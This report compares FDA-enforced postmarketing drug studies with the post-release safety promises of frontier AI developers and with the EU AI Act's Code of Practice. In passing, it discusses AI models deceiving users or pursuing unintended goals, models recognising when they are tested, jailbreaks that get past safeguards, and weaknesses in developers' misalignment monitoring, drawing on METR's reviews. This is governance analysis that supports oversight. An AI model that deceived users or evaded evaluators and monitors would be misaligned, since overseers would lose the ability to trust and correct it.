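Before the 2007 reform, the FDA often could not tell whether companies were doing their studies. The Inspector General's staff examined the agency's records of 2,353 studies, 91% of them promised rather than required, for drugs approved between fiscal years 1990 and 2004. They also interviewed project managers in 14 of the FDA's review divisions and checked 336 annual status reports that companies had submitted, or should have submitted, in fiscal year 2004.

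Of those 336 reports, 35% were missing or contained no information on the open studies. Some stated that the company had no open studies when it did. The FDA had checked the accuracy of only 30% of the reports it received, and five divisions had checked none. One official said that information on a study was very hard to find.

The records were too poor for the Inspector General to calculate a reliable completion rate. The FDA's database gave a start date for only 6% of the studies and an original completion date for 21%. The investigators could tell whether a study was on time for only 18 of the 145 that the FDA had accepted as fulfilled in 2004. Fifteen of the 18 were late, by about five months on average. The FDA disputed the finding that it could not readily track progress and pointed to recent improvements, but it agreed to improve its database and make sure staff checked the reports.

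The contractor's 2008 evaluation followed all 743 study commitments attached to 245 applications that the FDA approved between fiscal years 2002 and 2005. By December 2006, companies had fulfilled 224 of them, or 30%, and the FDA had released companies from another 28. Of the 491 still open, 19% were delayed.

The most common reason for delay was difficulty recruiting patients. The timing of the FDA's requests also mattered. FDA reviewers often found a gap in the evidence early but did not tell the company that they wanted a study until the last weeks or days before the approval decision. Of 90 commitments that companies heard about in this last phase, 65% were fulfilled or on schedule, compared with 84% of the 49 that the FDA raised earlier. The comparison is small, and late requests may have concerned harder problems, but it suggests that some studies were already at risk of delay before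 they began.

The FDA was also slow to review annual reports, missing its three-month target for 47% of the 36 sampled. Reviewers said they gave this work low priority, partly because they could not penalise companies that fell behind.

Finished studies were often useful. Of the 144 fulfilled commitments whose outcome the contractor could check, 74 led to a change in the drug's label, such as a better dose or a warning about taking it with another medicine.

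### What has happened since the 2007 law

The 2007 law required the FDA to conduct a yearly review of the studies that were open when the law took effect. *The Seventeenth Review of the Backlog of Postmarketing Requirements and Commitments*, which the FDA wrote for Congress, counts 1,636 such studies and classes 98% of them as closed by the end of 2024. The closed studies include some that the FDA released companies from, which made up 406 (26%) of the 1,553 studies that its drug centre oversaw. Companies had fulfilled 1,119 (72%).

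Mezher reports that a September 2017 analysis in the *New England Journal of Medicine* used the FDA's 2015 figures to follow newer studies, which stemmed from requirements and commitments made in 2009 and 2010. After five to six years, companies had completed 54% of the studies, 25% were delayed or ongoing, and 20% had not started. The analysis recommended that the FDA use its power to fine, explain why it released companies from particular studies, and set deadlines based on how long similar studies had taken. It also credited the agency with clearing much of the old backlog and setting up a public database.

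FDA officials replied in the same issue that the analysis mixed requirements with commitments and ignored justified delays. They also said that the 20% of studies listed as "not started" included some that companies had begun and later stopped. By their own count, 88% of requirements were progressing on schedule in 2015.

The last objection is fair, but the 54% and 88% figures do not contradict each other. A trial with a 2020 deadline that has met every milestone due by 2015 is on schedule but incomplete. The FDA's figure shows whether companies are meeting their deadlines, while the critics' figure shows how much doctors and patients have learned so far.

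The FDA's annual report for fiscal year 2024, published in 2026, also focuses on schedules. On 30 September 2024, 70% of open requirements and 80% of open commitments were on schedule. *FDA finds most postmarketing requirements, commitments progressing on schedule* (Eglovitch, 2026) said that most manufacturers had met their requirements and commitments that fiscal year. This overstates the result, because 616 of the 1,147 requirements on schedule had not started, as their planned start dates had not yet arrived.

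Reporting has improved since 2004 but is still incomplete. In fiscal year 2024, the FDA expected annual status reports on 750 drugs and biological products. It received 78% on time and 9% late, and did not receive the other 13% during the year.

Vague wording can also make a requirement hard to enforce. Herder cites a review of requirements that the FDA issued between 2009 and 2012, which included 110 clinical trials. For many of the trials, the descriptions did not make clear whether the trial would be randomised, what it would compare the drug with or how many patients it would enrol. Brennan reports that officials may be reluctant to delay an approval to settle such details. A company can then run a weak trial and argue that it has met the requirement.

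### Are requirements more likely to get done?

If legal force made the difference, companies would complete more of their requirements than of their commitments. The FDA's figures for September 2024 show the opposite:

| | Requirements | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Open studies that were behind schedule or terminated | 489 of 1,636 (30%) | 79 of 386 (20%) |
| Set in fiscal year 2018 and since fulfilled | 112 of 316 (35%) | 69 of 100 (69%) |
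| Set in fiscal year 2018 and now delayed | 75 of 316 (24%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Set in fiscal year 2018 and since released | 64 of 316 (20%) | 13 of 100 (13%) |
| Set in fiscal year 2019 and since fulfilled | 113 of 280 (40%) | 62 of 87 (71%) |

However, the two groups contain different kinds of study. The share of open requirements that were off schedule, meaning delayed or terminated, varied with the legal authority behind them. It was 41% for paediatric studies (252 of 620), 25% for safety studies under section 505(o)(3) (218 of 885) and 17% for trials after accelerated approval (19 of 113). None of the 18 studies under the animal efficacy rule was off schedule, because most of them cannot begin until there is an emergency.

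Paediatric studies often have to wait for safety data from adults, and many diseases common in adults are rare in children. The true figure for delays is probably higher than 41%, because when the FDA extends the deadline for a paediatric study, it treats the new deadline as the original one.

The type of product matters too. Studies of biological products are more often on schedule than studies of conventional drugs, and they make up about half of the open commitments but only about a quarter of the open requirements. The FDA's counts make it possible to separate the two types of product and leave out the paediatric studies. These are the shares that were off schedule:

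| | All requirements | Requirements without paediatric studies | Commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional drugs | 415 of 1,196 (34.7%) | 180 of 720 (25.0%) | 44 of 188 (23.4%) |
| Biological products | 74 of 440 (16.8%) | 57 of 296 (19.3%) | 35 of 198 (17.7%) |

Within each type of product, the gap shrinks to less than two percentage points, which could easily be chance. Most of the difference in punctuality therefore comes from the kinds of study and product in each group. Once these are taken into account, companies are about as punctual with studies they promised as with studies the law requires.

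The gap in completed studies is harder to explain. A rough calculation suggests that paediatric studies could account for only part of it. The FDA does not break down the 2018 requirements by legal authority, but paediatric studies make up 38% of open requirements today. If they made up the same share of the requirements set in 2018, about 120 of those were paediatric. Even if companies had fulfilled none of these, they would have fulfilled 112 of the remaining 196, or 57%, which is still below the 69% for commitments.

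Longer timetables for requirements explain some of the remaining difference between requirements and commitments. By September 2024, 15% of the 2018 requirements were pending or ongoing and still on schedule, compared with 2% of the commitments. Some of the difference is probably also because companies can refuse commitments that look difficult.

A better test would compare the same kind of study before and after it became legally binding. The 2007 law allows a rough version of this comparison because it turned many safety studies from promises into requirements. By December 2006, companies had fulfilled 45% of the commitments attached to drugs approved in fiscal year 2002, four to five years earlier. After a similar time, they had fulfilled 44% of the commitments and 31% of the requirements set in fiscal year 2020. These figures give no sign that legal force sped studies up, but the comparison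 is weak because the pandemic disrupted trials in 2020 and the newer requirements include paediatric studies, which the contractor left out of the earlier count.

These figures don't show what would happen if the FDA regularly fined companies for missing deadlines. In the first ten years that it had this power, companies saw no one fined, so requirements differed less from commitments in practice than in law.

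Completion rates for voluntary studies also leave out those that companies refuse to do. If the maker of the arthritis pill had declined to study heart attacks, a purely voluntary system would have recorded no commitment and therefore no failure. Companies have finished only 35% of the studies the FDA required in 2018, but that makes 112 finished studies, some of which the FDA might not have got by asking.

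## What frontier developers promise to do after release

Frontier developers write their promises into safety frameworks and can change them without a regulator's consent, whereas a drug company has to agree with the FDA on the terms of a promised study.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework, assess its models' risks throughout their life cycle, and set thresholds above which it would consider those risks intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds. The commitments are voluntary and give no authority the power to punish a company that breaks them. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, lists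 twelve companies that have published a framework.

### The current frameworks

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. The report assesses the dangers of all the company's publicly released models.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) deals with capabilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. The company's newer *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a procedure for detecting critical safety incidents, investigating them and reporting them to outsiders, but this procedure is not a planned study. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI also promised to restrict the use of its models in political campaigns and lobbying, and to monitor the use of released models for signs of violations.

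Google DeepMind published the latest version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) in April. Its safety page describes protocols for detecting dangerous capabilities "throughout the model lifecycle". This wording covers released models but specifies no date or event that would trigger a new test. The company involves outsiders "where required or appropriate", so unless a law requires it, Google DeepMind decides when to involve them. An independent analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new version's stronger security standard but calls its governance section thin. It concludes that the framework still relies on the company's internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

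Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* covers catastrophic risks from chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI. xAI (2026) tests for three kinds of behaviour: vulnerability to misuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses, such as hacking. Both lists identify what testers should look for, but the FDA's letter about the arthritis pill also specified which patients to compare and when the results were due.

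| Company | Framework | Version and date | Wording that bears on released models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | 3.4, 8 July 2026 | A Risk Report "every 3-6 months" on all publicly deployed models |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | 2, 15 April 2025 | Tracks capabilities that create "new risks of severe harm" |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | A procedure for detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents |
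| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework | 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Detection of dangerous capabilities "throughout the model lifecycle" |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework | 2, 8 April 2026 | How Meta "manages and prepares for" capabilities that could lead to catastrophe |
| xAI | Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework | 30 June 2026 | Evaluation of "individual model behaviors" |

In an earlier framework, xAI (2025) described the thresholds, metrics and procedures that it "may utilize" to make its models safer. Because the framework said "may", xAI could have used none of them without breaking its promise.

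### What Anthropic promises in detail

Anthropic's policy contains several promises about models in use, and some have deadlines.

| Promise | Deadline | Question to answer | Softening words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a Risk Report | Every 3 to 6 months | Has a model crossed a risk threshold, and do its benefits justify the remaining risk? | "we will likely analyze similar models collectively" |
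| Publish a separate analysis of a significantly more capable model | When Anthropic releases the model | How does the model change earlier risk analyses? | "that we determine" |
| Maintain safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Continuous | None stated | "Specifics may change" |
| Get outside reviews of Risk Reports | Reviewers have 30 days to comment | Do the evidence and reasoning support Anthropic's conclusions? | "We will work toward a practice" |
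| Commission a review of Anthropic's compliance with its own procedures | About once a year | Did Anthropic keep its main procedural commitments? | "approximately" |
| Pursue the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap | Set for individual goals | Depends on the goal | "not hard commitments" |

The Risk Report is the closest of these to a drug company's required study, but it is an assessment and does not have to involve a new test. Anthropic must present evaluations of each released model and their results, but the policy does not prohibit it from presenting evaluations that it ran before release, even if users have since connected the model to new tools.

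Anthropic used to promise something closer to repeated testing. Its 2023 policy required evaluations every three months. From October 2024, the policy required a comprehensive assessment once a model had accumulated six months of improvements after its initial training, or after a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure of how far training has scaled up. The current policy has no such schedule.

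The policy commits Anthropic to testing its safeguards continually. The company uses red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report successful attacks. It may change the details but must keep the protections at least as strong. It has not fixed how it will test for dangerous capabilities. The company says it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" about which evaluations would establish whether a model has them.

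Some of the thresholds are nevertheless specific. A model crosses the one for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. Anthropic would also consider the threshold crossed if AI progress doubled in speed, automation was plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seemed likely to accelerate further.

If a model crosses this threshold, Anthropic must get an outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and is "significantly redacted", meaning readers of the public version could not properly judge the report's conclusions. Anthropic decides whether both conditions are met. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, can also request a review.

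Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment as needed after the threshold is crossed, but only in two situations. In the first, it has a clear lead over its rivals and cannot yet make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. In the second, all its rivals with comparable models can make such a case, and Anthropic's own protections are weaker than theirs. In other situations, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy normally decide what to do. If their case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies pose similar risks, the board and the Trust must also approve the Risk Report. None of these clauses commits Anthropic to withdrawing a model that people already use.

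### Why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Until 24 February 2026, Anthropic promised not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. If an evaluation showed that a model was too dangerous for its current safeguards, the company had to improve them or stop. Version 3.0 of its policy removed that unilateral commitment.

Anthropic argues that the total danger from AI depends on every developer. If one careful company paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Anthropic therefore separated what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and declined to follow the industry-wide recommendations alone. It acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

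Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected that the change broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions (Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). The AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin later listed it among the actions that made him question what kind of company Anthropic was. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) recounts the exchange that followed, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change as necessary for flexibility. He also argued that the company had done many other things for safety at a high commercial cost, including supporting state laws when regulation was unpopular.

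GovAI, an AI policy research centre, took a more favourable view in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It judged that it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow. But it thought the overall effect would depend on how Anthropic carried out the changes and how other companies reacted.

GovAI's point is a good reason to drop a promise that would mislead people, but it does not make the new policy more reassuring. A promise to pause matters most when pausing would let rivals get ahead, and Anthropic now wants to be free to continue in that situation. The change is also somewhat at odds with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

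Competition had already led OpenAI to loosen its framework. Fortune reported in April 2025 that OpenAI would consider releasing a model with a "critical" risk if a rival had already released a similar one. The company had previously said it would not release any model with more than a "medium" risk. Anthropic writes that the best solution is probably for third parties to oversee all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are good enough.

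Anthropic can still pause releases voluntarily, and on 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). The pause applied to new releases, so it did not create a duty to test the models already in use.

### How companies change their promises

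At Anthropic, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company must publish each new version by the date it takes effect and record the differences in a public log. It published five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

The log makes changes easy to trace, but it does not prevent the company from loosening a rule it finds inconvenient. Anthropic (2026) acknowledges on its page about the policy that in 2024 it finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It explained that the extra time had improved the tests, and it extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The delay was trivial and the reason may have been sound, but a drug company could not have lengthened its own deadline after missing it.

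Anthropic made another change on 8 July 2026, allowing Risk Reports to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. It said this would make the reports more thorough. The next report came out on 14 August and covered its models as of 15 July, 30 days earlier.

The other companies also expect to revise their frameworks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has a section on how the company approves updates. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its framework since May 2024, and xAI wrote in 2025 that it planned to "continuously review and adjust" its own. Regular revision makes sense when the technology changes quickly. But to check whether a company kept a promise, a reader needs the version in force when the company made that promise.

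Companies have also begun to separate their legal duties from their wider promises. OpenAI (2026) introduced the *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices fit new laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. That act lets the state penalise large developers for breaking their own published frameworks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* includes internal practices that go beyond the new laws. Anthropic likewise calls its *Responsible Scaling Policy* voluntary and deals with additional legal requirements in separate documents.

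Calvin criticises Anthropic's separate compliance framework as weaker, and says it contains no binding provisions on models the company uses internally. Amodei also defends this arrangement as necessary for flexibility. If the law penalises only breaches of the compliance document, a company can put its more ambitious promises in another document, where a regulator cannot enforce them. Whether a promise is binding can therefore depend on which document it is in.

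### Whether companies keep their promises

Several organisations have graded the frameworks, but their grades do not show how often companies keep their promises. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses the frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. These criteria measure the quality of the promises, so a company could score well with a plan that it never carried out.

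Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' practices more broadly. Anthropic received the highest overall grade and led in five of the six areas, while OpenAI led in risk assessment. xAI, the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral failed. The grades combine matters such as research, governance and transparency, so they can't be used to tell whether a company repeated a particular test on time.

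Individual deadlines give more direct evidence of whether developers keep their promises. In its February 2025 draft framework, xAI (2025) planned to publish an updated version within three months. The next version is dated 20 August, three months late. Anthropic has so far kept to its timetable for Risk Reports, publishing the first in February 2026 and the second in August.

In the second report, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that guard against dangerous uses, according to a blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, and it then revised its past assessment of the risk from known types of chemical and biological weapons. The disclosure shows that regular reporting can reveal a problem, but also that a promise of continuous protection can fail for months before anyone knows.

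One of Anthropic's Roadmap goals closely resembles a well-drafted postmarketing commitment because it had a subject, a comparison, a measure of success and a date. In February 2026, the company promised that by 1 January 2027 it would develop an internal way of finding jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting past a model's safeguards. The method had to match or exceed the combined ability of all the participants in its bug bounty programme. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company built an automated system and compared it with bug bounties that ran from April to September 2026. It declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early. However, Anthropic set the goal, did the comparison and decided that it had succeeded, whereas for a drug study the FDA would have made that final decision.

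### What outside reviewers could see

METR's reviews of the August Risk Report offer a more independent check. The first, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), was published by METR on 20 October. It dealt with the risk that Anthropic's models might pursue harmful goals that nobody intended. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from its July models low. But they thought the risk was low mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because the company's safeguards or training had made them safe.

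This distinction matters for models in use because better tools can increase what a model can do. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

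Jurkovic and colleagues relied only on the internal version of the Risk Report, so they could judge Anthropic's reasoning but not check the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to redact their review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers made minor edits in response to the company's comments but did not change their conclusions.

METR got much more access for a second project, which it published on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but the public got less of the evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk and to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

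On the same day, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such disagreements could matter in practice because Anthropic's own judgement about its main threshold determines whether the policy requires an outside review.

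Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to that of employees. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes this as a voluntary commitment and calls for a law that would include such evaluators. They could examine evidence that a written report leaves out. Until such a law exists, their access depends on Anthropic's cooperation.

### Testing agreements with the US government

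The US government can also test models by agreement with their developers. In August 2024, the US AI Safety Institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after their public release. The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops measurement methods and is not a regulator. In 2025 the government renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

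The agreements cover released models, but the announcement set no dates for repeat tests and no questions for testers to answer. It described joint research on evaluating models and reducing risks, and feedback to the companies on possible safety improvements. Government testers could, for example, return to a model six months after release and try to get past its safeguards with newer tools. If they succeeded, they could tell the company, but the announcement gave them no power to make the company fix the problem.

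## What European law requires after release

Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, the European Commission can order a developer to reduce the risk from a released model or take it off the market. The Commission has had this power since 2 August 2026 and acts through its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models. But the act contains little detail on how a developer should study a model after release. Most of that detail is in a voluntary Code of Practice.

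### The act, the Code and the rule for high-risk systems

Article 55 of the AI Act applies to developers of general-purpose models with *systemic risk*, meaning a risk of large-scale harm. As adopted, the act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) gives examples of such harm, including chemical and biological incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

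Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattacks. The duty covers risks from a model's use as well as its development, so it continues after release. However, Article 55 sets no date for a repeat test and does not specify what it should measure.

The Code of Practice fills in some of these gaps. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025) is an unofficial website that reproduces the final text of 10 July 2025. A company that signs the Code can use it to show that it complies with the act, but under the Code's own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. To fine a company for breaking a promise in the Code, the Commission would have to show that the company had also breached the act.

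Article 72 of the act requires "post-market monitoring" of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or decides who gets a loan. The provider of such a system must plan how to collect and analyse data on its performance for as long as it is in use. A frontier developer would have this duty only if it supplied a high-risk system itself, for example a recruitment tool built on its own model.

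Article 72 also does not yet apply to these systems. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that amendments to the act postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The delay does not affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted when the delay was still a proposal.

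Developers have until August 2027 to make models released before 2 August 2025 comply with the EU AI Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

| Source of the duty | Whom it covers | Legal force | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 55 | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Binding | 2 August 2025 (2 August 2027 for models released earlier) |
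| Code of Practice, Safety and Security chapter | Developers of these models that sign the chapter | Voluntary | When the company signs |
| Article 72 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Binding | 2 December 2027 (2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products) |

### What signatories promise to monitor

Under Measure 3.5 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories promise "appropriate" monitoring of models already on the market. This monitoring is to help them judge whether a systemic risk has become unacceptable and whether they need to update the model report they gave to the AI Office. They also promise to use their best efforts to collect information for forecasting when their models will reach higher levels of risk.

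The monitoring must gather information about the model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Propensities are the ways a model tends to behave, such as deceiving its users, and affordances are the tools and access it has. The words "and/or" seem to allow a company to collect only some of this information. A company that uses its model in its own products must also monitor it there, so OpenAI must monitor its models in ChatGPT.

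The Code lists eleven possible methods. A company could collect feedback from users, run bug bounties, or search malware and online forums for signs of misuse. It could also analyse conversation records in a way that protects privacy, track breaches of its terms of use, or examine model reasoning that is hidden from users. Signatories must take the list into account, but the methods are only examples. A company that relied on user feedback and conversation records could argue that it had kept its promise without running a planned test of the released model.

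Another part of the Code provides for planned tests. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories must name "trigger points" in their safety frameworks at which they will run lighter evaluations, such as automated ones. A trigger point can be a date, a stage of development, an increase in users or the addition of new tools. The company chooses the trigger points and must justify them. One developer could therefore commit to a test every three months and another to tests at certain stages of training, and both could comply.

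### Free access for outside evaluators

The most specific promise in Measure 3.5 is to let outsiders test the model. Signatories must give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version on the market, as far as the risk in question is concerned;
- that version's *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers, if this is available;
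- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards, along with its chain of thought if available.

Each kind of access helps evaluators learn something different. Tests on the public version show whether its safeguards hold against the attacks evaluators try. Tests on the version with the fewest safeguards show how much harm the model could do if someone got past the public version's safeguards, perhaps with a method nobody has discovered yet. The chain of thought can show whether the model recognised that it was being tested.

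The company may not train its models on evaluators' tests without permission, or take legal or technical action against evaluators for publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service or misusing confidential data about users. The company can delay publication by up to 30 business days, or longer in exceptional cases, for example if publishing the findings would materially increase the risk. METR had less protection when it reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report, because Anthropic could have vetoed that review.

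The company still has a lot of control over access. It publishes the criteria for choosing evaluators, decides how many are adequate, and may let fewer of them use the version with the weakest safeguards. It does not have to give access for a risk on which the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a suitable reference model. Where the company must give evaluators access, Measure 3.5 does not require anyone to run a particular test or finish it by a certain date.

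### From a finding to a new report or a recall

Before a signatory releases a model, it must explain to the AI Office in a *Model Report* why it considers the systemic risks acceptable. The report must also list the foreseeable conditions under which this reasoning would fail. For each relevant evaluation, the report must include the results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs, so that officials can judge some of the evidence themselves.

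Under Measure 7.6, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's reasoning. This could be one of the conditions the company listed, a serious incident or near miss with this model or a similar one, or a change in how people use the model. Better evaluation methods can also trigger an update if they suggest that the earlier assessment was materially inaccurate, even when the model has not changed.

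If the company deliberately changes the model, for example by giving it new tools, and the change triggers an update, the company must finish a full new assessment before releasing the change. For other triggers, it only has to complete the update within a "reasonable amount of time".

The deadline is firmer for each company's most capable models, whose reports it must update at least every six months. Each update must rest on a full assessment of systemic risk, which includes evaluating the model. A company would therefore find it hard to rely only on pre-release tests, though Anthropic's own policy allows this in its Risk Reports.

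The company can skip a six-month update in three situations:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
- the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every systemic risk.

The first exception depends on the company noticing that its model has changed, which may require a test. The six-month rule also stops applying once a model is no longer among the company's most capable, even if millions of people still use it. The company must still respond to new evidence, but it no longer has to look for it on a regular schedule.

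If a risk is no longer acceptable, or soon will not be, Measure 4.2 requires the company to bring it back to an acceptable level before continuing. The company can add safeguards and, as necessary, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It must then assess the risks again.

For example, suppose a model refuses to help with chemical weapons, and the company argues in its Model Report that the risk is acceptable because the model could not plan a synthesis even without safeguards. Eight months later, outside evaluators connect the version with the fewest safeguards to a new chemistry tool, and it produces a workable plan. The original argument no longer holds, so the company must update the report and reassess the risk. If the risk is above the level the company has defined as acceptable, the company must strengthen its safeguards or limit access to the model, and withdraw the model if that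 is not enough.

The company itself sets the level of risk it considers acceptable. The Code requires it to define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to leave a safety margin for errors and later gains in capability. A company that sets tiers that allow more risk could still keep the model on sale. The AI Office can question the company's choice because it receives the report within five business days of an update. The report must be unredacted unless national security law requires redactions. The company may take up to 15 more business days if it sends an interim report and the office considers it to be acting in good faith.

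The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their Model Reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, and they may remove sensitive parts. The Code does not provide for a public list of overdue updates like the one the FDA keeps for drug studies, so outsiders may not know whether a company has missed its six-month deadline.

Serious incidents have separate deadlines. A signatory must send its first report within two days of learning that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. It has five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment. The final report is due within 60 days of the incident's resolution and must explain the root cause.

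### Companies that did not sign

Most of the relevant developers have signed the Code, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The signatories include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the act.

Meta still has every duty in Article 55, so it must assess and reduce the systemic risks of any model the article covers, before and after release. But it has not promised to update a Model Report every six months or to give outside evaluators free access to a version with few safeguards. It can comply by other methods if it shows the Commission that they are adequate. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission said it expected companies that had not signed the Code to compare their measures with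 the Code's. It also warned that these companies might receive more requests for information and access to their models.

The Code may therefore influence Meta's conduct even though Meta has not signed it. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI developers, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office now expects developers either to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters in another way. If officials do use the Code to judge compliance, a company that rejects it has some freedom to choose its methods but more to explain to them.

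xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. This chapter contains all the measures on monitoring, outside evaluators, Model Reports and withdrawal, so xAI has made the same promises about released models as companies that signed the whole Code. Its partial signature affects the chapters on transparency and copyright, where it must show by other means that it complies with the act.

### What the Commission can order

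Developers' duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission could start enforcing them in August 2026, which gave developers a year to adjust. During that year, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with companies. The Commission still describes these talks as its first choice and says it may use its formal powers if they are not enough.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do |
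|---|---|
| 91 | Request documents and information |
| 92 | Evaluate a model, itself or through independent experts, when the information is insufficient or to investigate a systemic risk |
| 93 | Require a company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| 101 | Fine a company |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials who are testing a model ask for its weights, its source code and the ability to inspect and modify its state while it runs. They can demand as much access as the company's own employees have. They can also make the company switch off any logging that would show how they tested the model, which makes it harder for the company to prepare for the next test.

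The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. When judging their independence, it must consider whether they have had contracts with the model's provider, or any other provider, over at least the previous 12 months. This could rule out some of the most experienced testers, because few organisations can evaluate frontier models and several of them work with providers.

Wilson Sonsini (2026), a law firm, puts the maximum fine at 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, whereas the FDA can fine a drug company about $15 million in one proceeding. The Commission does not have to prove that a model is dangerous to impose a fine. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, says that refusing an information request or blocking an evaluation is "finable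 on its own" (The Next Web).

The Commission must send a company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply before it can impose a fine. It has five years from the end of a breach to act. This period restarts each time the Commission takes a step such as requesting information, up to ten years in total in most cases. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage to health or safety and the company appears to have broken the act.

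None of these articles expressly lets the Commission order a company to carry out a particular study. If a developer never repeated its tests after release, officials could test the model themselves or argue that the lack of testing breached Article 55. A voluntary promise to retest a model could also become enforceable if the company included it in commitments under Article 93. A company can offer these commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make them binding. If the company then breaks them, the Commission can reopen the case.

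### How the Commission has used its powers

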